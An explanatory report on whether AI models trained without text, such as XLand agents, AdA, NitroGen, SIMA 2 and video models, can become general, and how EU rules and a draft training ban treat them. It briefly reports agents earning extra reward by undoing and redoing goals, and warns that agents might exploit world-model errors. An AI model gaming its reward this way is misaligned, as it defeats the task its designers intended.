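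They also trained the agents in five generations, using distillation, in which a new network learns partly by copying the choices of an older one. The best agent of each generation taught the next and was also one of its opponents. In the first two generations, an agent that had achieved its goal earned more reward by undoing it and then achieving it again, which encouraged it to keep changing things and seeing what happened.

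According to DeepMind (2021), each agent in the last generation played about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The best agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve. It could also play versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that the researchers had kept out of its training.

"Some reward" can mean a single point out of 900, so this is a generous measure of breadth. On selected hand-designed tasks, the agent earned about 39% of the 900 points, and after another half-hour of training on each task, it earned 77%. A new network with the same half-hour of training earned 9%, and nothing on most of the tasks, so the agent had clearly learned something that carried over from one XLand game to another.

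### Learning within a few attempts

The 2021 agent had to do well at its first attempt. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced its successor, AdA, which could improve over several attempts. The researchers added rules to XLand that turn some objects into others, and often hid these rules, so that even a brilliant player would have to experiment. In one task, the player has to hold a black cube, but the world doesn't contain one. The player has to create it by bringing the right objects together, and bringing the wrong ones together destroys the ingredients.

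AdA gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each attempt, but AdA keeps its memory, a transformer that can draw on about the last 1,800 steps, or four minutes of play. In training, AdA earns rewards on every attempt, so remembering which combination failed raises its total score. Over billions of steps, reinforcement learning trains AdA in a general method of experimenting. The weights are frozen during testing, so any improvement from one attempt to the next is in-context learning. As in the experiments by Chan and colleagues, a recurrent network, an older design without a transformer's attention mechanism, failed to learn this way.

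The main version of AdA drew its training tasks from a pool of 25 billion, made by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. A program kept an archive of the tasks on which AdA seemed to have the most room to improve, and replaced them as AdA got better.

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with 100 people on 30 new tasks, after the people had practised on 23 others. Both improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly. The comparison somewhat favoured AdA, because the people reported that the game lagged and AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, which would take more than 400 years at normal speed. The result still shows that AdA adapts quickly, since adaptation depends on how fast an agent learns a task it hasn't seen. But all 30 tasks used XLand's objects and relations, and the people could have learned many other kinds of task just as quickly.

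### What size, memory and variety added

AdA adapted better as the researchers enlarged its transformer from six million weights to 265 million, especially when it had many attempts at a task. Lengthening its memory had a similar effect. The largest network did much worse than one with 23 million weights when it learned from scratch, but clearly better when it began by copying a network of that size.

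Networks trained on the pool of 25 billion tasks also did better than networks of the same size trained on 200 million, and the larger network gained more from the extra tasks.

Another experiment tested variety more directly by training one group of networks in 4,000 different worlds and another in a single empty room where only the objects' starting positions changed. Both groups had nominally the same number of tasks. In the room, networks with more than 42 million weights did worse than smaller ones, while in the varied worlds performance kept improving with size up to at least 75 million weights. The two groups had different teachers, so variety may not explain the whole difference. But the result fits the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, and it suggests that making a network larger helps only if its world is varied enough.

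AdA was also small compared with language models. Based on the researchers' estimates of the compute used per step, its training took at least 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, around one five-hundredth of the limit that Scher and colleagues propose for a moratorium. Its failures are therefore poor evidence about what a much larger agent of the same kind could do.

### Where the agents failed

Some hand-designed tasks contained situations that the program rarely or never produced. In one, the 2021 agent had to build a ramp to reach an object on the other side of a chasm. It fell in and stayed there. None of its training worlds had contained a place it couldn't get out of, and Stooke and colleagues suggest that it had learned to act as if no such places existed.

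In another task, the other player followed the agent around, and the agent had to lead it onto a particular floor. The agent never experimented with the other player's behaviour, so it didn't discover that it could do this. It learned an easy version of the task in half an hour of further training, so it could learn the skill but hadn't done so in its earlier training.

AdA failed a task called Spacer Tool, which people were able to solve. The player must get two objects close together, but the objects vanish if the player lifts or touches them, so the player has to push them with a third object. AdA still failed after a person's demonstration had been put into its memory. Demonstrations helped AdA with some other tasks, but they didn't give it any ability it had previously lacked in the six tasks that the researchers tried with human experts.

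Spacer Tool uses only ordinary XLand objects and rules, so the program could in principle have generated it, but tasks where one object serves as a tool for moving another were extremely rare. The range of tasks an agent can handle may therefore be narrower than the range its training program can generate, and closer to the range it often generates.

There was at least one exception. The 2021 agent had to reach a pyramid on a higher floor with no ramp leading up to it, a situation that could not occur in training. It threw objects about until a slab landed against the upper floor, then froze the slab in place and walked up it. The success was partly luck, and the agent failed when it needed several ramps. Still, it solved the problem by combining skills it had learned separately.

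### Thousands of commercial games

Other researchers have since released task generators that anyone can use. XLand-MiniGrid puts XLand's system of rules and goals on a flat grid, which takes much less computation to simulate, and *Kinetix* (2024) applies the open-ended approach to physics-based control tasks. Universities can use these generators to study such agents without DeepMind's budget, although people still decide what each generator can produce.

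Commercial games offer more variety than any of these generators, because thousands of designers have worked on them separately. But most recordings don't show which buttons the player pressed. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) used videos in which players display a picture of their controller in the corner of the screen, with the buttons lighting up as they press them. The researchers trained a network to read these pictures, which it did with 96% accuracy for buttons, and used it to label 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They hid the controller from the agent so that it couldn't read the button presses off the screen.

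The agent, also called NitroGen, learned by imitation. It sees one frame and predicts the next 16 actions. To test whether its experience carried over to new games, Magne and colleagues left one game out of its initial training, then trained it on a limited amount of footage from that game. They compared it with an identical network trained only on that footage.

In a 3D action role-playing game, with 30 hours of footage, the earlier training improved success by 52% in combat, 25% in navigation and 5% in tasks specific to that game. These are relative gains, so a 52% gain would raise a 40% success rate to about 61%. In a game seen from above at an angle, a style less common in the training videos, the gain averaged only 10% across different amounts of footage.

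NitroGen has evidently learned skills that many action games share. It has learned much less about how to work out the rules specific to a new game, which AdA does well. This is probably partly because NitroGen is designed to react to a single frame and has no memory of what it has tried. The training data may explain the rest. It covers a thousand games, but over half the footage comes from action role-playing games and platformers, where players mostly run, jump and fight.

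NitroGen isn't a test of learning without language either. Magne and colleagues removed the part of the original design that handled text, and NitroGen can't follow instructions. But they kept SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained on captions, so NitroGen's exposure to language counts as inherited.

### Why SIMA 2 has a language model at its core

Google DeepMind, which built the XLand agents, took a different approach with its SIMA series. These agents play commercial 3D games through the screen, keyboard and mouse, following a person's instructions. In *SIMA 2* (2025), the team replaced most of the original design with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model. They trained it on recordings of people playing, mixed with some of Gemini's original training data, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

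SIMA 2 did much better than the first SIMA in games that neither had played. In Minecraft, the first SIMA could complete only two of 50 kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 kinds. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded in only about 19% of attempts at a sample of these tasks. The team credits Gemini's general knowledge for much of the improvement, and contrasts SIMA 2 with earlier "brittle" agents, which learned from scratch.

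Language models did poorly without training on gameplay. Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded in 3.2% of tasks in the games used to train SIMA, and the larger Gemini Pro in 7.0%. Newer language models may do better, judging by GPT-6 Astra's progress on ARC-AGI-3. But ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based, while many of SIMA's tasks need quick and precise control.

The switch to Gemini is not strong evidence that language is necessary, because DeepMind did not first build an equally large agent without language and see it fail. The first SIMA already used pretrained image encoders, and SIMA 2 differs from it in size, data and training method as well as in its knowledge of language. The tests also favour a language model, because every task is given in words. When told to find a campfire in an unfamiliar game, the first SIMA failed to connect the instruction with what was on the screen. An agent without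 language might have trouble with the instruction but still be able to learn the game.

A simpler explanation is that adapting Gemini took less training than starting from scratch. Gemini already had knowledge of Minecraft, menus and several human languages, so Google's team only had to teach it to act. An agent starting from nothing would need an enormous amount of experience to become as broad. Training Qwen3-14B, a fairly small language model, took roughly 1,500 times as much computing as training AdA, and nobody appears to have published a game-playing agent trained from scratch on anything like that scale. Google also wants an agent that people can talk to, which would be a good reason to use a language model even if it learned games no faster.

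Cost and convenience therefore probably explain most of the decision. The decision is good evidence that starting from a language model is the cheapest known way to build a broad game-playing agent, but only weak evidence that it is the only way. A language model is also not always the better starting point, since Dreamer 4 outperformed the Gemma agent in Minecraft.

The case for language is stronger when agents are judged on their range of abilities. SIMA 2's abilities in fields other than games all came from Gemini, and it kept most of them after training on games. Its scores fell by about 8% in programming, 15% in competition mathematics and 20% in advanced science questions, relative to the original model. AdA has no comparable abilities in these fields.

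### Can a world model remove the limit?

The main objection to this approach is that an agent can become general only within the range of tasks its designers defined, and most of the evidence supports this. XLand's second version allows at least 10⁴⁰ tasks, but all of them are combinations of three colours, four shapes and four relations. An agent could master every one without encountering arithmetic or a proof. Increasing the number of training tasks from 200 million to 25 billion made AdA better at XLand, but there is no reason to think that adding more would have made it good at anything else.

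A learned world model might remove this limit, since it can generate places that no programmer described. *SIMA 2* reports that the agent, trained only in games and research simulations, could navigate realistic streets and landscapes generated by Genie 3. The paper gives examples rather than success rates, and the agent did best at walking to things. Still, it is encouraging that skills from cartoonish games carried over to such different scenery.

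But an agent needs a task as well as a world. XLand's program tracks the position of every cube, so it can check whether a goal has been met. A world model like Genie produces only pictures, so something else has to choose a goal and judge from the pictures whether the agent has achieved it. The SIMA team uses Gemini for both. One copy proposes tasks that look achievable, and another scores a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts.

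The method worked in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 had not trained on. On a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, the agent improved over several rounds until it scored above 50 on all of them. In some cases it did better than recordings of people. It learned skills that nobody had demonstrated to it in that game. But a language model judged its attempts, and would also set the tasks if that step were automated. Adding Genie 3 brings in language a third way, through the written prompts that describe each world.

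An agent could do without some of this help. V-JEPA 2-AC took its goals from photographs, and AdA's curriculum chose tasks by how much the agent still had to learn. Combining those methods with a world model trained on silent video would give an agent endless practice with little or no exposure to language. This would probably help most with physical skills, because video covers far more situations than any hand-written simulator. But a world model is unreliable outside the range of its footage, and an agent might learn tricks that work only because the model is wrong. Footage of people at work also shows very little of the mathematics they do in their heads.

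Designers could add mathematics more directly by writing it into the generator. Programs can check the position of three cubes, but they can also check formal proofs, run code and generate unlimited exercises. AlphaZero reached superhuman chess through practice of this kind. An agent that practised on proofs and programs as well as physical tasks might become somewhat more general without reading any human text, although its designers would have to decide which formal systems it needed. The objection therefore holds for the agents built so far, but the limit comes from their generators, which people can broaden.

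## What happens when training on text and training on images or video are compared directly?

Robots, video generators and game-playing agents differ from language models in so many ways that their results rarely show what text contributed. A fairer test would be to train two models of the same size with the same amount of computing, one on text and one on something else, and give them the same tasks. Lupyan and colleagues, who predict that models trained without language would struggle to become general, call this kind of comparison the most direct test.

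A fair comparison is hard because language models and video models take different kinds of input. Researchers have to put each task into two forms, and one form may be easier than the other. For example, a picture of a maze shows which cells touch. When a 21 by 21 maze is written out row by row as text, each cell is 21 places away from the one directly below it, and the language model has to work out that they are neighbours.

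### The same puzzles as pictures and as text

*Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, a 2026 ICML paper, compares a pretrained video generator, CogVideoX1.5-5B, with a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B. The video generator has five billion weights and the language model has four billion. The researchers froze both models and trained only a small set of added weights for each task.

The language model received each puzzle as a grid of numbers in plain text and had to write out the solved grid. The video model received a picture of the puzzle and had to generate a clip that showed the puzzle for the first half and the solution for the second. The researchers took the last frame as the model's answer. An answer from either model was right only if the whole grid matched the correct solution.

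The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training on 100 and 500 examples of each task. In Hitori, the player blacks out repeated numbers on a five-by-five grid. Langton's ant is a simulated insect that turns and repaints cells according to fixed rules, and the models had to predict the grid ten steps later.

| Task | Video, 100 | Text, 100 | Video, 500 | Text, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
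| Sudoku, 4 by 4 | 91 | 78 | 94 | 86 |
| Sudoku, 9 by 9 | 60 | 1 | 60 | 6 |
| Hitori | 92 | 28 | 94 | 64 |
| Connect 4, winning move | 85 | 69 | 89 | 69 |
| Chess, mate in one move | 8 | 24 | 20 | 44 |
| Maze | 94 | 0.5 | 100 | 19.5 |
| Maze larger than those in training | 59 | 0 | 88.5 | 6 |
| Shortest path | 70 | 5 | 91 | 32 |
| Langton's ant | 8 | 1 | 83 | 21 |

The video model needed far fewer examples than the language model on every task except chess. With 5,000 examples, the language model caught up on small Sudoku and nearly caught up on Hitori and ordinary mazes, but on full-size Sudoku it still scored only 55%, compared with the video model's 86%. The researchers think the language model did better at chess because its training text contained a lot of chess.

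The video model also did better than the language model on ARC-AGI, the first of François Chollet's puzzle sets, where each puzzle comes with only two to five worked examples. With two attempts per puzzle, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8%. The comparison on ConceptARC, which sorts similar puzzles by concept, included more models. Wan2.1, a video generator with 14 billion weights, averaged 41%, CogVideoX 33%, and the best language model 24%. But two other video generators scored only 24% and 19%, so video training doesn't guarantee an advantage.

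The scores for individual concepts are surprising given the argument that understanding exact numbers depends on words. On counting puzzles, Wan2.1 scored 83% and both Qwen models scored 13%. On puzzles about order, Wan2.1 scored zero and the Qwen models scored 27%.

### How fair was the test?

The layout of the puzzles probably explains much of the video model's lead. The researchers also tested cellular automata. On two-dimensional grids such as Conway's Game of Life, the video model got at least 91% right after 50 examples, while the language model needed about 300 to do as well. On one-dimensional versions, where the cells form a single line and can be written as text without losing their layout, neither model was clearly ahead.

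The language model also had to produce the finished grid without writing out any reasoning first. OpenAI's o1-preview, which does reason in steps, solved 21% of the ARC-AGI puzzles in a single attempt, compared with 12.5% for the adapted video model. But o1-preview is a different and probably much larger model, so its score doesn't show how much the tested language model would have improved by reasoning in steps.

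To try to remove the problem of format, the researchers used a model that accepts both pictures and text. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles. It solved 6% of new puzzles when it received them as text and none when it received them as pictures. They then trained it on ten examples of a simpler task, copying out the grid in a picture. In 96% of tests, it repeated one of the ten training answers, whatever the picture showed.

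The video model had also been exposed to language. CogVideoX makes videos from written prompts, so its training at least paired videos with text. Such generators usually also contain an encoder trained on text, in which case the model would have inherited that training too. The researchers gave it the same neutral text input every time, so the prompt could not have supplied an answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model learns something useful about spatial puzzles from video. It can't show whether a model could have learned as much without captions, and the researchers did not match the amount of computing or data used in the two models' original training.

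### Training on both from the start

Researchers have more control if they train models from random weights and choose all the data themselves. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) at Meta and New York University, who described text as a lossy compression of reality, did this in *Beyond Language Modeling*. Their standard model used 1.5 billion weights at a time. It learned text by predicting the next token and pictures by removing noise. They varied the data mixture between runs.

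In the largest comparison, one model learned from 520 billion tokens of text, and the others learned from the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of visual data. The researchers measured how well each predicted new web text. Adding silent video did not hurt these predictions and may have helped very slightly. Adding captioned images made them slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to captions reading differently from ordinary web pages. On a second collection of text, less like the training data, all the mixed models did a little worse relative to the text-only one.

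The benefit in the other direction, from text to images, was much clearer. When Tong and colleagues kept the amount of visual data fixed and added text, the model became better at generating images. As they point out, part of the reason may be that the model received its instructions in words, so understanding words better would help it draw the right thing more often.

Text also helped with a task less related to language: predicting a robot's next camera view from four frames and a movement. The researchers started with 50 billion tokens of this navigation data and compared the effects of adding 50 billion tokens of different kinds of data. Ordinary video helped most, even more than additional navigation data, but plain text helped too. In a related test, a model did about as well when navigation made up 1% of its training data as when it made up much more.

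Adding half a trillion tokens of video barely made text easier to predict, though it probably should have helped more if the model were learning general reasoning skills from video. This is modest evidence that video contains little of what a model needs for abstract work, or at least little that it can't learn more directly from text. But predicting ordinary web pages seldom requires picturing a scene, so this measure could easily have missed other benefits.

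Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, looked for such benefits by training pairs of models on identical text, including captions and text from illustrated documents. One model in each pair also received the pictures, while the other received blank filler in their place. In the largest pair, where each model used three billion weights at a time, average scores on 15 general tests of language, knowledge, mathematics and programming were almost the same. On spatial problems posed entirely in words, the model trained with pictures scored 44.3% and the other 39.9%.

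The pictures helped most with problems that require keeping track of an arrangement, such as planning how to rebuild a tower of blocks. The model that had seen pictures solved 27.6% of these problems, compared with 21.0% for the model that had not. The same group's earlier study, *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), reports a similar gain on mazes and maps described in words. These gains are useful but small. A model that had never seen a picture still scored about nine-tenths as high on spatial problems as one that had, and the gain disappeared at one of the six model sizes that Wu and colleagues tried.

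### How much data pictures need

Tong and colleagues also asked how developers should divide a larger computing budget between a bigger model and more data. They trained models of many sizes at several budgets and found the best size N and number of tokens D for each budget C. For text, the results followed

N ∝ C^0.47 and D ∝ C^0.53

and for images

N ∝ C^0.37 and D ∝ C^0.63

With ten times the computing power, a developer should therefore make a text model about 3.0 times as large and train it on 3.4 times as much data, but make an image model only 2.3 times as large and train it on 4.3 times as much data.

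The difference grows with model size. Eliminating C from each pair of formulas gives D ∝ N^1.13 for text and D ∝ N^1.70 for images, so the ratio of image data to text data should grow as N^0.57. Compared with a model with one billion weights, the ratio should be 14 times as high for a model with 100 billion weights and 51 times as high for one with a trillion. These are long extrapolations, since the comparisons behind them went up to about 10²¹ FLOP.

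A mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a few of many small sub-networks, can reduce the difference. When the researchers fitted the same formulas to models of this kind, the exponents for data were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images. By the same arithmetic, the ratio would grow only about fivefold at 100 billion weights and tenfold at a trillion.

The formulas describe how to use a given amount of computing, not what a model can do after training, and an error in predicting an image can't be converted into an error in predicting a sentence. The figures of 14 and 51 therefore don't show that a model needs that many times as much computing to learn from pictures. The formulas do suggest that a very large model trained on vision would need an enormous supply of images or video, both of which are plentiful.

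Even this study doesn't isolate vision from language. Most of its models received images through SigLIP 2, an encoder trained with captions. Models that used raw pixels instead were worse at generating images but came fairly close to the SigLIP 2 models at answering questions about pictures. With more compute, raw pixels might be the better way to test what models can learn from vision alone.

### Pixels alone

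In *Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models* (2023), Bai, Geng and colleagues made an early large attempt to train models without any language. They converted 1.64 billion images and video frames into 256 tokens each, then trained models with up to three billion weights to predict the next token, as a language model does.

To give the model a task, a user shows it a series of pictures that follow a pattern. For instance, the series might alternate photographs with outlines of the objects in them and end with a new photograph for the model to outline. Bai and colleagues included many such series in training, with objects, distances or body positions marked in colour. People had therefore chosen many of the tasks, as they did for XLand, but without using words. The model saw text only where writing happened to appear in the pictures.

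The model could do many visual tasks reasonably well and a few very well. It located key points on objects with 81.2% accuracy in a dataset it had not trained on, while three specialised models scored between 68.0% and 78.6%. Larger versions predicted better, as did versions trained on more varied data.

The model did badly when the pattern involved numbers. In one example, where the pictures were meant to convey a counting task, it drew an apple in the shape of a pear. It also failed to continue a sequence of digits. It solved some puzzles from non-verbal intelligence tests, but the researchers gave only examples, not a success rate. They call the question of whether such models can truly generalise "wide open", partly because theirs was so small compared with language models.

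Fan and colleagues later trained larger models on web images, some with captions and some without. The models trained with captions stopped improving at about three billion weights, while those trained without them caught up and were still improving at seven billion. When the researchers used ImageNet, a smaller and less varied collection, larger models did no better than smaller ones, so variety evidently mattered here too.

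These models can't even name what they see until someone connects them to words, so their success is evidence about seeing, not reasoning.

### Learning to read from pictures

These models still learn some language. Fan and colleagues found that training on the few images that showed charts, tables or documents greatly improved answers about such images. A looser filter, which kept the half of the images with any writing, raised the score for text and charts from 26.8 to 33.2. When they increased the number of training images from one billion to eight billion, questions about text and charts were the only kind on which the model kept improving throughout. Writing in the images is therefore a very good explanation for the model's skill at reading.

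Image models can learn the meanings of words as well as their shapes. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv3, a family of image models that Meta trained without captions, mostly on public Instagram posts. They printed 1,561 words, names and made-up words on the same 96 backgrounds. For each one, they measured how the model's internal numbers changed when the letters replaced a scrambled patch. Then they checked which words had similar effects.

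The two largest DINOv3 models learned from pictures alone to connect the names of many countries with their capitals, such as "germany" with "berlin". For 60% of the countries tested, the capital was among the ten words most similar to the country's name, compared with 0.6% by chance. In one of the models, the printed name of an animal or object was also usually closer to photographs of that thing than to photographs of any other of the 1,000 kinds.

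The models did much worse on synonyms. They found the right one at most 10% of the time, compared with 69% to 74% for models trained on text. The study doesn't show that they could understand a sentence. Size doesn't explain what they did learn about words, since other image models with a billion or more weights, including a small one from the family that Fan and colleagues trained, showed no sign of this knowledge. The Instagram images may have contained more useful writing, but Gjølbye and colleagues could not establish where the knowledge came from.

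Their result suggests that incidental exposure to writing matters more than its small share of ordinary footage would imply. Pictures of document pages contain far more writing. *Scalable Visual Pretraining for Language Intelligence* (2026) reports that further training on such pictures led to better results on text-based tests of scientific reasoning than further training on text extracted from the same pages, presumably because the images preserved equations, tables and diagrams that extraction damaged.

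### Comparing abstract work

Systems trained mainly on text can now prove new theorems and write large programs. Apart from game-playing systems like AlphaZero, which work within fixed rules, none of the models described here that learned without text has done anything comparable. Some of them failed at abstract tasks, but others were never tested on any.

The model that Bai and colleagues trained belongs in the first group, because it could have drawn the next digit and didn't. By the usual rule of thumb, its training took

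6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (4.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 7.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

A lack of computing alone does not seem to explain the image model's failure. The largest model that Wu and colleagues trained without pictures used slightly less, about 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the same formula, yet it solved 21% of the block-stacking problems, where a single illegal move in a plan counts as failure. So at roughly equal computing, training on text produced some ability to plan with symbols, while the model trained on images could not continue a row of digits.

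That is fair evidence that models learn abstract tasks more efficiently from text, though the comparison is rough. The text model was three years newer and had a better design, with many extra weights that it used only when needed. It was also tested in words, the format it handled best.

Most of the other models trained without text belong in the second group. V-JEPA 2 and the image models from Fan and colleagues produce summaries of images or video, so they can't write a proof by themselves. They are also small. The largest of those image models processed eight billion images of 256 tokens each in training, which took roughly 9 × 10²² FLOP. Qwen3-14B, itself a fairly small language model, took more than 30 times as much. Evo2, the DNA model, used an amount of compute comparable to Qwen3-14B's and could infer simple rules from examples, but training on DNA did little to encourage learning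 anything like mathematics. None of these results shows a large model failing after training on varied video or simulation.

Researchers could run a better test with the method of *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* if they first trained a large video model without captions or visible writing. Chess was a poor choice for measuring abstract ability, because one model had probably been trained on text about it and the other had not. Researchers could instead invent a formal game, with its own symbols and rules, and count how many examples each model needed to learn it. If the video model stopped improving no matter how many examples it received, and larger versions stopped at the same point, the case that language is necessary would be much stronger.

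## Would the absence of text be a safe test for exempting a model from a training ban?

Nobody has yet trained a very large video model without captions or visible writing and then tried to teach it abstract work. If governments agreed to a training ban now, they would have to decide whether to exempt such a model without knowing what it could learn. Exempting it because it used no text would assume that models need text to become generally capable, and that inspectors can tell whether a model has learned from text. A European Union rule already relies on something close to the first assumption.

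### Europe's test for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, such as documenting how they built a model and publishing a summary of its training data. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to do many distinct tasks competently, but doesn't explain how to measure either. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text (including computer code) or speech, or turn text into images or video.

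The Commission chose these abilities because a model can use language to reason, store knowledge and communicate. "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities," it adds. That is a fair description of the models on the market in 2025. The Commission doesn't argue that other data could never produce a model with that range, and the description doesn't imply it.

The test also classifies a model by what it can produce, which may not reflect what it learned from. It may miss a vision-language-action model that started from a language model but outputs only motor commands. It arguably covers a world action model that turns a written instruction into predicted video, even if that model learned far less from text. A developer could also train a video generator on captions, remove the part that reads prompts, and release a model that only continues existing footage.

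Under the guidelines, a model that meets the test is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, and one that fails is general-purpose if it can do a wide range of them. The European Commission tells companies that the test is "not an absolute rule". Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

The Commission has revised the test once, raising the threshold from 10²² FLOP in the consultation draft to 10²³ FLOP in the published version, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two. It did so because its examples of models below 10²³ FLOP all came from non-commercial research groups. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly to postpone its rules on high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), also a law firm's update, gives two different 2026 dates for guidelines on general-purpose models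 but still puts the threshold at 10²³ FLOP, so the test appears to be unchanged. The test is now backed by enforcement powers, which the EU's AI Office gained on 2 August 2026. The office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler recounts in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Games, weather and proteins

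The guidelines give examples of models that would not count as general-purpose even if their training took 10²⁴ FLOP, including one trained specifically to play chess or video games and one trained specifically to simulate weather or physical systems. The Commission reasons that neither model can generate language, images or video from text, and that a narrow set of skills would confirm that it isn't general-purpose.

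The reasoning works for chess. It is less reassuring for an agent like AdA, which learned to work out unfamiliar games by experiment, or NitroGen, which learned from more than a thousand commercial games. The term "physical systems" is even vaguer. A weather model simulates a physical system, but so does a world model trained on a million hours of people cooking, driving and mending things. A regulator would need to find out whether such a model is narrow, and the test doesn't help with that beyond making an exception for models that turn out to be broad.

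Some large biology models already fall into this gap. ESM3, made by EvolutionaryScale, fills in missing parts of a protein's sequence, structure or function. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) judge that it could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, though they acknowledge that this is subjective and that other researchers think current biological tools add little real risk. They conclude that the AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3. The Act sets stricter duties for models that pose a "systemic risk", which can include the risk of biological weapons, but those duties apply only to models that count as general-purpose.

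Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, suggests that the Commission could either declare protein sequences a language or explain what would make a biological model general enough for the exception. The first remedy would be quick but would cover too much, because almost any data can be written as a sequence of symbols, including chess moves and motor commands. Qureshi and colleagues also think the guidelines' references to speech show that the Commission meant human language. The second remedy is better, but it requires the judgement about generality that the test was supposed to avoid.

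Even a wider definition might miss the version of ESM3 that worries Qureshi and colleagues most, the small one that anyone can download. They give its training compute as 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Hopkins gives about the same figure for the largest version, which is much more plausible. With 1.4 billion weights and 771 billion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP

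for the small version, well below the Commission's threshold unless the model went through its data many times.

These cases show that a model can be dangerous without being general. An exemption for narrow models would need a separate check for particular dangers, however it tested for narrowness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which defines frontier AI by general capability, raises the possibility of separate thresholds for specific risks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI more broadly, by capability in either general or specialised domains. It sets no fixed compute threshold and explicitly includes robots and other embodied systems.

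### A draft agreement with exemptions by use

The EU's rules attach duties to a model but don't stop anyone from training it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, whatever the data. Its definition of training covers reinforcement learning and self-play, so it would include an agent practising in a generated game world. Developers could do runs below 10²² FLOP freely. Runs between the two thresholds would need approval beforehand, and inspectors would have access to the training code and data.

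The draft has no exemption for models trained without text. It lets a technical body exempt particular activities, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and anything else its director considers safe. An exempt training run could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Exemption would therefore depend mainly on what the model is for.

Versions of the draft differ greatly in how they would treat an ambiguous case. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto an exemption, and any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site inspectors from both countries. In the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, an exemption needs a two-thirds vote of the executive council, and a run in that range is approved if the inspecting agency neither responds nor asks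 for more time within 30 days. A company with a large video model of uncertain generality would much prefer the second version.

The draft also restricts research on methods for training more capable general AI, but not narrow applications. MIRI's *Summary* lists medical diagnosis, industrial automation and scientific discovery among the uses the draft would permit. Scientific discovery is an odd example of a narrow use, because a system that could make discoveries across the sciences would need much of the mathematics and programming that the agreement is meant to keep AI from mastering. The permission only makes sense for tools confined to one kind of scientific problem.

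### A million hours of video

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 10 billion weights on a million hours of video. Its compressor turns each second into 1,024 tokens, for instance four frames of 256 tokens each. The corpus then contains

1,000,000 × 3,600 × 1,024 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹² tokens

and training takes

6 × 10¹⁰ × (3.7 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Ten times as much video would take 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding a 900-character caption to every ten-second clip would increase these figures by only about 2%, since the caption comes to perhaps 225 tokens and the clip to 10,240.

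The table compares silent footage without captions with captioned footage used to train a model that makes video from text.

| Training run | FLOP | EU guidelines | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours, silent | 2.2 × 10²³ | Fails the test for general-purpose | Needs approval |
| 1 million hours, captioned | 2.2 × 10²³ | Normally general-purpose | Needs approval |
| 10 million hours, silent | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Fails the test for general-purpose | Banned unless exempt |
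| 10 million hours, captioned | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Normally general-purpose | Banned unless exempt |

Under the EU rules, the outcome depends on the captions. The extra nine million hours make no difference, because training compute is above 10²³ FLOP with or without them and stays below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Under the draft agreement, the outcome depends only on compute. If negotiators added an exemption for models trained without text, it would depend on the captions too. Training on ten million hours of silent video would then be legal, but adding captions to the same footage would make it a violation, even though they increase the number of tokens by only 2%.

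The figures also depend on choices that have little to do with danger. A compressor that produced half as many tokens per second of video would halve the compute. V-JEPA 2, a smaller model, learned from a similar amount of video with about a third of the compute. A model with 10 billion weights could train on about 4.5 million hours of video, at 1,024 tokens per second of video, before reaching the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

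### What would an inspector look for?

An exemption would have to specify how much language the training data may contain. If it allowed no words in any form, the lowest of the four grades of text exposure, it would disqualify almost every useful system. A self-driving car learns from footage of roads, which includes signs with words on them. Most robot models take written instructions, and many start from networks already trained on text.

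An exemption that only required the corpus to contain no text files would be far too broad. It would allow screen recordings and even whole libraries converted into video. A workable rule would need to be stricter, for instance by excluding data that a model can predict well only by reading the text shown in it.

Inspectors could check for ordinary text fairly easily. The draft agreement already gives them access to the data, and software can find speech and writing in it, whereas one person would need about 500 years of full-time work to watch a million hours of video. Inspectors would not need to find everything. If the software missed 1,000 hours of screen recordings with 200 new words a minute, the training data would include about 12 million words, which is tiny compared with the corpus of any large language model.

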